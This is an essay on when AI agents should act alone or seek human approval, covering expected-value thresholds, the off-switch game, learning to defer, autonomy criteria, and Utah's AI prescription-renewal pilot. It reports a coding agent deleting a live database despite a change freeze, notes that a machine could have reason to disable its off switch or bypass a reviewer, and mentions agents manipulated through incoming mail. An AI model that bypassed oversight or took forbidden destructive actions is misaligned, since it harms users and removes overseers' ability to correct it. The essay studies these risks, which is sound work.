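Now suppose the agent is right 99 percent of the time, the benefit is $20, a question costs $2 of the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer never refuses wrongly. A weak reviewer catches 13.6 percent of bad commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that rate for paid testers in an experiment.

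| | A mistake costs $1,000 | A mistake costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 9.80 | −980.20 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| Ask the weak reviewer | 9.16 | −846.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

When a mistake costs $1,000, a perfect reviewer nearly doubles the value of the command, but the weak reviewer slightly lowers it. Asking the weak reviewer costs $2 and prevents only $1.36 of expected loss. At these costs, a reviewer is worth asking only if they catch more than 20 percent of bad commands.

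When a mistake costs $100,000, asking the weak reviewer is better than acting alone, but both lose a lot of money on average, so the agent should do neither. A company that allows any dangerous command as long as someone approves it would lose an average of $846.20 each time it followed that policy. Asking would beat doing nothing only if the reviewer caught at least 98.2 percent of bad commands. Otherwise, the company needs to change the action itself, for example by having the agent make a backup first.

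A weak reviewer also narrows the range in which asking is best. With a $1,000 loss, asking is best when *p* is between 10 and 99.8 percent with a perfect reviewer, but only between about 98.0 and 98.5 percent with the weak one. The agent should skip the command when *p* is below that range and run it without asking when *p* is above it.

The result depends heavily on *d*, and measurements of *d* vary a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, so they caught about 60 percent. At that rate, asking about the $1,000 command is clearly worthwhile, with a value of $13.77.

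The reviewer can also be another AI system, which lowers the cost of asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1 percent of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace. If we take *d* and *f* from these figures and assume the cost of asking is close to zero, review is worth about $18.65 when a mistake costs $1,000, but still loses about $77 when a mistake costs $100,000. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of cases, and the second was measured against users' approvals, which may include mistakes.

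### What a question can buy, and when to ask it

Reviewers in this formula can only allow or refuse an action, but a person can sometimes supply the right answer. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) study a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. When asked, the person names the true cause of the failure 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 percent of the time, and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time.

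With these costs, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59 percent chance of being right. At 40 percent, acting costs 7.0 units on average and asking costs 5.4, while at 80 percent, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold rises to 82 percent if a question costs 1 unit and falls to 24 percent if it costs 6. If a question costs 10 units, the robot should never ask.

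The value of an answer also depends on how people phrase it. When Pathak and Krishna replaced replies that used the robot's own list of causes with more natural replies, such as a remark that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Two of the four models they tested had no such drop. A designer who assumes that the robot will understand every answer would overestimate the benefit of asking.

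An agent may also have to decide how long to search for an answer before it asks a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask someone who may be busy. In a worked example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

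The single cost *c* combines the cost of asking with the cost of checking, which the person incurs only if they actually check. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the two. In its simplest case, asking is worthwhile when the expected value of a correction, minus the expected cost of checking, exceeds the cost of asking. A person who always clicks "yes" without looking avoids the cost of checking, but asking them has no value.

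### The off-switch game

So far, asking has been a rule that designers impose on a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have its own incentive to let a person switch it off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal may have reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot aims to produce the best outcome for a human but is unsure how good its planned action would be for her. It can act at once without asking her, turn itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to let it continue or turn it off. The action's value to her is *U*, and the value of being off is 0.

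A human who knows *U* and always chooses well will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of the better outcome in each case. If the robot decides alone, it must choose before it knows *U*, and the most it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth strictly more if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

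Suppose *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human blocks every harmful case.

If the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, she allows 1 − *e* of the good actions and *e* of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*, or 0.6 − *e*, which is more than 0.2 only when *e* is below 0.4. This is the reviewer inequality with equal stakes and no penalty for asking. The robot would be wrong 40 percent of the time if it always acted, so waiting helps only if the human errs less often.

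A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and it does worse by waiting if that person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is certain what it should do while taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler doesn't know what the car should do.

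They also derive a formula for cases between these extremes. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. The second is the value that would be lost if her overrides were random.

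Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it keeps waiting when it could be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. The original model assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

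A more basic difficulty for questions of permission is that the robot's own estimate of the human's error rate determines whether she gets a say. If the robot wrongly puts her error rate at 45 percent, it bypasses her. The game is therefore more useful for explaining why a well-designed machine would cooperate with an approval requirement than for replacing the requirement. That explanation still matters, because when a machine has reason to evade a requirement, compliance depends entirely on the barriers that prevent evasion.

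*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to repeated decisions. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or prepares to check. The human cannot override an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati prove that when the agent gains by acting more independently, the human is no worse off, provided the payoffs meet two conditions. A single shared function must account for whatever either side gains by changing only its own behaviour, and asking must carry a suitable burden. They treat these conditions as design requirements, so the guarantee depends on the designer setting the burdens and penalties correctly.

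### Learning to defer

A machine can also learn from past cases to predict when a person is likely to do better. In a branch of machine learning called learning to defer, developers train a system to decide whether the model or a human expert should handle each case.

An older approach, Chow's rule of 1970, sends a case to someone else when the machine's own risk of error is too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is optimal for a single decision if the risk estimate is accurate and the losses fit the rule's assumptions. Learning to defer also takes the expert's strengths into account. Suppose software reads 80 percent of both hip and wrist X-rays correctly, while a radiologist reads 95 percent of hips and 75 percent of wrists correctly. Chow's rule treats the two kinds of X-ray alike because the software's risk of error is the same for both. A system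 that has learned to defer sends the hip X-rays to the radiologist and leaves the wrist X-rays to the software.

The founding papers appeared in 2018 and 2020. Recent work considers experts who are harder to model than this radiologist. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose performance changes, and cites a separate method that allows for fatigue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with too many cases waiting. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers correcting an expert's answer instead of simply adopting it, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice that depends on the expert.

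These refinements bring the method closer to real approval work, but it still needs past cases with known right answers. Such records exist for X-rays but are scarce for an agent's rare, destructive commands. A system that learns to minimize the number of errors may also defer the wrong cases. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, an agent can be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to reverse. Developers therefore have to weight errors by their consequences, which again requires a figure for *L*.

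### When the confidence is wrong

All of these rules depend on the machine's probabilities being roughly accurate, or *calibrated*. When a calibrated machine reports 99 percent confidence, it is right in 99 percent of such cases. Small calibration errors can reverse a decision. If the server agent is right 97 percent of the time instead of 99, acting on the $1,000 command loses an average of $10.60 instead of gaining $9.80.

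Pathak and Krishna found far larger errors when they asked six open AI models to diagnose the robot arm's failures. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another always reported 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. The models also did not ask fewer questions when the penalty for asking became high enough that they should have stopped. The models were fairly small, and Pathak and Krishna leave tests of the most capable systems to future work.

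They ignore the model's own estimate and use its measured accuracy on similar cases. Derner instead builds a better estimate by combining ten sampled answers with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. With settings fitted only to household instructions, this system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions and had a lower cost than the alternatives in all 18 household comparisons. In two new kinds of workplace, its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher.

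Measurement therefore seems a good reply for routine actions in familiar settings, but a weaker one where permission matters most. Zero failures in 142 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent, which would be far too high for the $100,000 command.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a command has a small chance of destroying a company, a loss of $100 million. That risk lowers the command's expected value by $10 if the chance is one in ten million, and by $1,000 if it is one in 100,000. Whether the machine should ask first depends on which probability is right, but such losses are too rare for a company to tell the two apart from its own experience.

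One reply is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes instead of averaging over them. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), designers choose a level of loss that counts as unacceptable and a maximum probability of exceeding it. An agent may not take an action that breaks this limit, however large the benefit. This prevents many small benefits from outweighing a disaster, but designers still have to estimate its probability. The limit also has to cover all actions combined. If a fleet of agents takes a million actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that day is about 63 percent.

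Reducing *L* is often more dependable than estimating *p*. An agent with a $200 spending limit can't lose $100 million through purchases, whatever its error rate. Such limits work only for harms that designers can foresee and contain.

### Losses that fall on other people

Horvitz's rule recommends an action when its expected value is greater "for the user", which can leave out the interests of other people. If a garden robot's owner wants it to run a leaf blower at six in the morning, *p* is 1 and the robot needn't ask, even though the neighbours would object.

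Defenders of expected value can reply that *L* can include losses to people other than the user. If the owner gains 20 and each of twelve neighbours loses 5, the total is −40 and the robot should not act. This reply works for the calculation, but it doesn't settle whom the robot should ask. The owner has little reason to refuse, so his value of *d* for this kind of harm may be close to zero, and his approval would not mean that the neighbours had consented.

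Adding up gains and losses also allows one person's gain to outweigh harm to others. If the owner gained 100 instead of 20, the total would favour waking the neighbours, who would get nothing in return. A designer could give extra weight to losses among people who never agreed to the risk, but would have to judge how much weight is fair, because the formula can't determine that.

### Values without a price

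Some losses are hard to express as a number. It is unclear what *L* should be when an agent reads its owner's diary or breaks a promise she made to a friend. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly has implicitly assumed some set of utilities, which partly answers this problem. If the only alternative is doing nothing, a user who lets an agent act at 80 percent confidence is treating a mistake as four times as bad as a success is good, whether or not she realizes it.

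That reply works only for people who would accept some threshold. Someone may hold that an agent must never read her diary without her consent, no matter how sure the agent is that she would benefit. Putting a very large number on the loss would misrepresent her view, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh the loss.

*Proactive Service Agents* takes this view of authorization, saying it cannot be only a "soft penalty" that enough benefit could offset. An agent that doesn't know whether it has authorization may ask for permission, but it may not take an action with outside effects. Similarly, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding tool is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside party. For those, the user has to leave the automated-review mode or run the command herself. The agent then uses expected value only to choose among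 the remaining actions.

Uncertainty makes such limits hard to apply. Almost any command has some tiny chance of exposing private data, and an agent that refused them all would be useless. Designers have to decide how likely a violation must be before the limit applies, and the benefits of acting will probably influence that decision. But the limit still forbids any action that the agent knows would cross it, such as reading the diary, however much the owner would benefit.

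## Criteria for granting autonomy, and how it can be earned

A designer who can't assign a value to a loss can still ask whether anyone could undo it. Lists of criteria consist of questions like this. They don't produce a single total, as an expected-value rule does, but people can apply them without knowing exact probabilities.

### Eight criteria

Severity is how much harm an action does if it is wrong, including harm to people other than the user. It helps decide which actions need human approval, because human attention is scarce and should go where mistakes would do the most harm. The setting affects severity as much as the action does. Restarting a computer is trivial in an office but could kill someone in an operating theatre.

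Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects of a machine's action, how fast and at what cost. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers it the most important criterion, because a mistake that someone can undo is only a setback. Ghanem cites an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The instruction didn't stop the agent, but a stored snapshot preserved the data. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

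Approval doesn't make an action any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorizes it. It ranks a pending case note, which a caseworker can still amend, as more reversible than a completed filing, which takes a formal appeal to reverse. An undo option helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days and discovers the error on day 40, the deletion is irreversible in practice.

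Human review is possible only if the decision can wait as long as a competent person needs to judge it. If the person needs five minutes and the decision can wait only ten seconds, the remaining choices are to authorize the action in advance or not to automate it.

An independent check tests the result without sharing the machine's blind spots. Ghanem measures independence with a ratio, *ρ*, which is the share of the machine's own mistakes that a checker misses, divided by the share it misses of mistakes planted by someone else. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of its commands wrong and a checker misses 10 percent of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 0.5 percent of all commands will be wrong and get through. If the checker misses 30 percent of the agent's own errors, *ρ* is 3 and the figure rises to 1.5 percent. A checker from another company may not help much, because both models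 may have learned from the same public code. Where possible, Ghanem prefers fixed software tests and mathematical proofs, although these cover only the faults they were designed for.

Exposure to manipulation is how much a hostile person can influence the machine's inputs. An agent that reads incoming mail may open a message written to look like an instruction from its owner. A good record with honest senders is weak evidence that the agent will resist such messages, because an attacker will search for one that works.

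An instruction is clear if the machine can tell what its user wants and whether that covers the action it is considering. "Clean up the old files" doesn't specify which files are old. A machine could carry out its interpretation of that request perfectly and still delete a file its user needed.

A machine's reliability has to be proven in the conditions where it will work. Software that reads scans well at one hospital may do worse with another hospital's scanner or patients.

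Consent from the people who bear the risk differs from the other criteria because it concerns who is entitled to decide. A patient may accept a small risk for convenience, but a hospital manager can't accept it for her just because patients would do better on average. When the risk falls on strangers, such as everyone near a road, nobody can collect individual consent, so public rules have to take its place.

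### An assignment rule for software security

Ghanem's rule sets the highest level of autonomy allowed for each kind of action by AI systems that write, defend and test software. It uses five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability (whether an independent check exists) and adversarial exposure.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Low consequence, quick and automatic undo, a strong independent check and little exposure to attack |
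| Bounded autonomy, within limits set beforehand and with a live veto | Either reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for review; or all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
| Approval of each action | High consequence or hard to reverse, with enough time for informed review |
| Advice only | Hard to verify, and either high consequence or exposed to attack |
| Always a human decision | Changing the specification or the machine's limits, replacing or retraining a model, disabling a control, accepting the remaining risk, or signing off an incident |

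Under this rule, software may sort security alerts with full autonomy, because sorting changes nothing in the systems it monitors. It may block a suspicious address within set limits if the block expires automatically. It needs approval to scan a live system for weaknesses. It may isolate a live server under bounded autonomy if someone has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise needs approval.

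An accountable person decides what counts as "low" and "high" and records the decision. That person may also have to choose between rows when an action fits more than one. For example, an action with serious consequences that is reversible, verifiable and safe from attack fails only one condition for full autonomy, so it qualifies for bounded autonomy. If there is also time for review, it fits the row for approval too.

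If an action is urgent, irreversible and impossible to check, there is no time for approval and no safe limit to set in advance. Ghanem says the machine may not take such an action. This rule works for most software, where doing nothing is often tolerable, but it is less convincing when doing nothing could also kill someone.

### Why one failed criterion may have to decide

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start from an earlier decision, whether to build an agent at all. They list six conditions that favour one:

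- Nobody can fix the steps of the task in advance.
- The task involves messy or ambiguous information.
- It requires action in several systems.
- People can check progress along the way.
- The team can contain the risk.
- The team has committed to a measurable advantage over a simpler tool, such as cutting delays in discharging hospital patients by 20 percent over 90 cases.

A task that meets most of these six conditions is a good candidate for an agent. But Arora and colleagues list "anti-criteria", any one of which rules out an agent: a fixed workflow already does the job well enough, nobody can verify the outcome, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat.

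The two papers disagree about irreversible actions. Ghanem allows a machine to take them after informed approval. Arora and colleagues oppose building the agent, but if one is built, they put irreversible high-stakes changes in a prohibited tier that no instruction can override.

Their own example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, complicates this because it is plainly high-stakes yet passes. It probably passes because its policy forbids it to sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients or change standing medication orders. If so, the anti-criterion applies to what the agent may do itself, and a team can satisfy it by forbidding the dangerous actions.

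A prohibition works even if reviewers are careless, which matters because some reviewers approve many dangerous commands. The drawback is that a person has to do the work instead of the agent. If a tired employee just pastes in the command the agent suggested, the prohibition achieves little more than an approval prompt would.

Both papers rightly avoid adding up scores, since high scores on some criteria can hide a dangerously low score on another. Suppose a company scores each action from 0 to 10 on five criteria and lets the agent act alone if the total reaches 35. A command to delete a customer database might get 10 for clarity, 10 for reliability, 9 for protection from manipulation, 9 for ease of checking and 0 for reversibility. Its total of 38 is higher than the 35 of a calendar agent that scores 7 on everything, but if the command is wrong even once, the data can't be recovered.

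Adding the criteria together also treats them as independent, when they depend on one another. For example, checking an action afterward helps less if the action can't be reversed, because the check can only discover the damage.

If failing one criterion is enough to rule out autonomy, the criteria need thresholds, because almost every action fails at least one of them to some degree. Nobody can unsend an email, for example, and no check is fully independent. People can dispute where the thresholds are set. It also helps to treat a failure as ruling out only the current form of the action. If deleting a database fails on reversibility, the company can let the agent move it to storage for 30 days instead. But if a patient refuses to let a machine decide, redesigning the machine does not replace her consent.

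### Four actions compared

Ghanem says physical systems need separate treatment because their effects are often impossible to undo. The eight criteria are general enough to cover these systems, and they distinguish quite clearly between four familiar actions.

| | Drafting an email | Deleting a shared database | Emergency braking | Changing an insulin dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Low while the draft is unsent | High for everyone who uses the data | High, since a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash | High, since too much insulin can kill |
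| Reversible? | Yes | Only with a tested backup | The driver can release the brakes but can't undo a crash | Partly, since sugar counteracts an excess if someone notices |
| Time for review | Plenty | Plenty | Almost none | Often minutes or more, but the patient may be asleep |
| Independent check | The user reads it | A list of current users and a test of the backup | A second type of sensor | A separate blood test |
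| Exposure to manipulation | Some, through incoming mail | High if the agent reads outside text | Low, though odd objects can fool sensors | Low if the device is secure |
| Clear instruction? | Usually | Often not, since "old data" is vague | Yes | The target is clear, but meals and exercise may be unknown |
| Proven reliability | Easy to measure | Few past cases | Testable, but weather and roads vary | Measurable for each patient, but illness changes it |
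| Consent | The user asked for it | Colleagues may not know | Other road users never agreed individually | The patient can agree |
| Sensible arrangement | Act alone, but don't send | Approval each time, after a backup | Act alone, with a driver override | Act alone within agreed limits, with approval beyond them |

Deleting a database and emergency braking are both dangerous, but only the deletion needs human approval, mainly because it can wait. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react, so it might hit a pedestrian before anyone could approve the braking.

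Urgency favours autonomy only when a wrong action does much less harm than a failure to act. A car that brakes needlessly usually just jolts its passengers. A missile battery may have as little time to act, but if it fires at a friendly aircraft, it kills the crew. Ghanem's definition of consequence covers only the harm from a wrong action, so his rule works poorly in cases like braking.

Whether a machine should need human approval can depend on the time of day. A machine that doses insulin can reasonably request the patient's approval at lunch, but at three in the morning a patient whose blood sugar is falling may not wake up to respond. Limits agreed with a doctor beforehand let the machine act without approval at either time.

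### What counts as proof of reliability

Suppose a machine fails in 1 of every 1,000 trials. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. A machine that fails at least this often would therefore rarely pass about 3,000 trials in a row, so such a run shows, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

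One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. A developer who instead fixes the fault and starts again is testing a new machine, and repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. If ten machines that each fail on average once in 1,000 trials take the 3,000-trial test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Filing the same kind of invoice 3,000 times is little evidence that an agent can handle unusual ones. Somebody also has to check the agent's work, because wrong figures that nobody detects won't appear as failures in its record.

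*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

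Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. A larger fleet would shorten the testing, since 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. But developers may change the software in that time, and the cars must drive on the kinds of roads where people will use them. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles, but a car that causes fewer injuries might still cause more deaths.

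### Better than whom?

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A car could be safer than that average and still be more dangerous than a careful, sober driver, who would take on extra risk by letting it drive. The average may be good enough to judge whether a technology reduces deaths overall, but it is a poor standard for someone who drives better than most.

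In medicine, AI systems are usually compared with a competent professional. Utah is testing this comparison in a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical licensing board that clinicians were agreeing with the system as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the system is accurate. Two doctors may share a blind spot, and a system could disagree with doctors only as often as they disagree with one another, yet make more dangerous mistakes when it does.

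A third standard is the best alternative the person can actually get. Doctronic, the company behind the system, says that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas. If the machine doesn't renew a prescription, a patient in one of those areas may go several weeks without blood pressure tablets. The state reasoned similarly when it considered whether the system should be required to have access to patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of that access against the information that clinicians across the country ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

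For the person at risk, the right standard seems to be the best available alternative, as long as no realistic alternative is left out. The alternatives should include a nurse on the telephone and a machine with a doctor checking it, as well as no care at all. Otherwise, a company could justify almost any system by pointing to places where people have no care.

### Utah's staged permission

Under earned autonomy, a machine's permission widens as it performs reliably and narrows when it fails. The Utah pilot has this structure on paper. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, sets out three phases:

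1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The system may renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients must consent and can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a human physician.

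The biggest change comes between the first two phases. Physicians review every case in both, but in the second the patient may already have taken the pills when the physician finds a mistake, so the review loses most of its ability to prevent harm.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes advance review of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much stricter than the agreement's 250 patients in total. By the summer, seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had tested the system's recommendations but not unsupervised renewals.

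In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. But these were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the information the system had collected, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. The state has since begun an independent review.

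The agreement lists measures, such as the rate of agreement between physician and machine, but sets no threshold for starting the next phase. Utah's later agreement with a company called Legion, which covers psychiatric drugs, sets thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 percent would miss the first target, and so would 97 percent, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

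Numerical targets make it harder to widen permission just because everyone is impatient, but Legion's target leaves some doubt. Four disagreements in 250 requests would meet it, and that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 percent. A needless request for a blood test also counts the same as a dangerous renewal. A better target would add a separate limit on serious errors.

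Regulators can also narrow or withdraw permission. Utah may end the agreement at any time for any reason, and it removed several drugs from the list after safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement sets no error rate that would force a return to advance review, although one would be easy to write. If a system's true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has only about a 1.4 percent chance of failing three or more times in 500 cases. Three failures in 500 would therefore be good grounds for bringing back the physician during an investigation. One death might be enough, because a second death would be far worse than the extra review.

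Eleven members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This addresses worries about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would follow. The experiment has kept growing, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI in October.

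### What an update does to the record

A track record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, but its three phases are based on the number of patients and don't restart when the software changes. A new model could therefore operate under permission granted because of an earlier model's record.

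TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, worries about a related danger she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool that people have already accepted, with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic has an obvious reason to make such a change, since reviewers judged the system overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to physicians. Its co-founder says the company can "tune the system" to approve more, though the state says it isn't in a hurry. Such tuning would let the machine decide cases that now go to physicians, and the existing agreement figures don't cover those cases.

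Ghanem would have a person authorize any change of model and measure *ρ* again after each one. Arora and colleagues want to test boundaries as well as accuracy. After an upgrade, they would retest their hospital agent to check that it avoids prohibited actions and hands over the cases it should.

After an update, it would be more practical to match the amount of retesting to the change than to make the system earn its autonomy again from the start. Starting over every time would be safest, but a system that changes weekly would never earn autonomy, and its developer might delay useful repairs. Correcting the spelling in a message requires almost no retesting. A system with a new model should probably need human approval before it acts until it has passed the old tests and handled a new set of real cases.

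### Easy cases and rare hard ones

Most prescription renewals are simple, so a machine can build up an excellent record without handling a case it would get wrong. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, a blood thinner that was safe when first prescribed can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

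The numbers support him. With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, the first phase averages little more than one patient per drug, and since some drugs are much more common than others, many may have no patients. Suppose a hidden danger of this kind occurs in 1 of every 500 renewals. There is about a 61 percent chance that the first 250 contain none. To show at 95 percent confidence that the machine misses fewer than 5 percent of these dangers, reviewers would need to see it catch 59 in a row, which would take around 29,500 renewals.

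Defenders of earned autonomy can answer that the machine only has to recognize hard cases and pass them on, not solve them. This is a good answer, but the record must then show what share of hard cases the machine mistakes for easy ones, and overall agreement is a poor measure of that. Testers can measure that share much faster by writing difficult cases themselves, such as a patient on blood thinners who mentions black stools only in passing, though they can include only the dangers they think of.

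Hostile users are a special hard case. On its page about the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, and that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That assurance does not cover people who try to trick the system into supplying drugs.

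If a mistake would be grave and testers can't be confident that the machine recognizes the danger, the machine shouldn't decide whether to call a physician. Safin and Balta distinguish escalation, in which an agent stops because it judges that it should, from a checkpoint, at which it always stops. Utah could put a checkpoint on blood thinners and let the machine renew allergy tablets without approval. The state would then extend that permission drug by drug, once each drug had enough difficult cases to justify it.

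## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Requiring a physician to approve blood thinners protects a patient with an ulcer only if the physician notices the ulcer. Every approval requirement assumes that a person who reviews a bad action will stop it. To do that, the reviewer has to pay attention to the request, recognize that it is wrong and refuse it in time. Psychologists were studying how people fail at this long before AI agents existed, and their explanations still fit much of what experimenters find today.

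### The work that automation leaves to people

The classic argument against the premise is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider an operator unreliable try to automate the operator's job, then leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine, which people do badly, and taking over when it fails, which automation makes them worse at.

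Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand may be clumsy at it after months of watching a computer. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but a sudden failure doesn't allow time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job also needs more skill than normal.

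The most important of these ironies for approval is that operators must check a computer installed to make better decisions than they can. The computer weighs more factors, faster and more precisely, so operators can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", because if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it.

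That claim seems too strong in general, because checking a decision is often easier than making it. Someone who couldn't write a backup script may still see that one is about to delete the wrong folder. The argument is strongest where checking a decision means making it again, as with a drug dose that depends on dozens of measurements.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, and that machines should fail in obvious ways. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice at handling failures.

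### More automation, worse recovery

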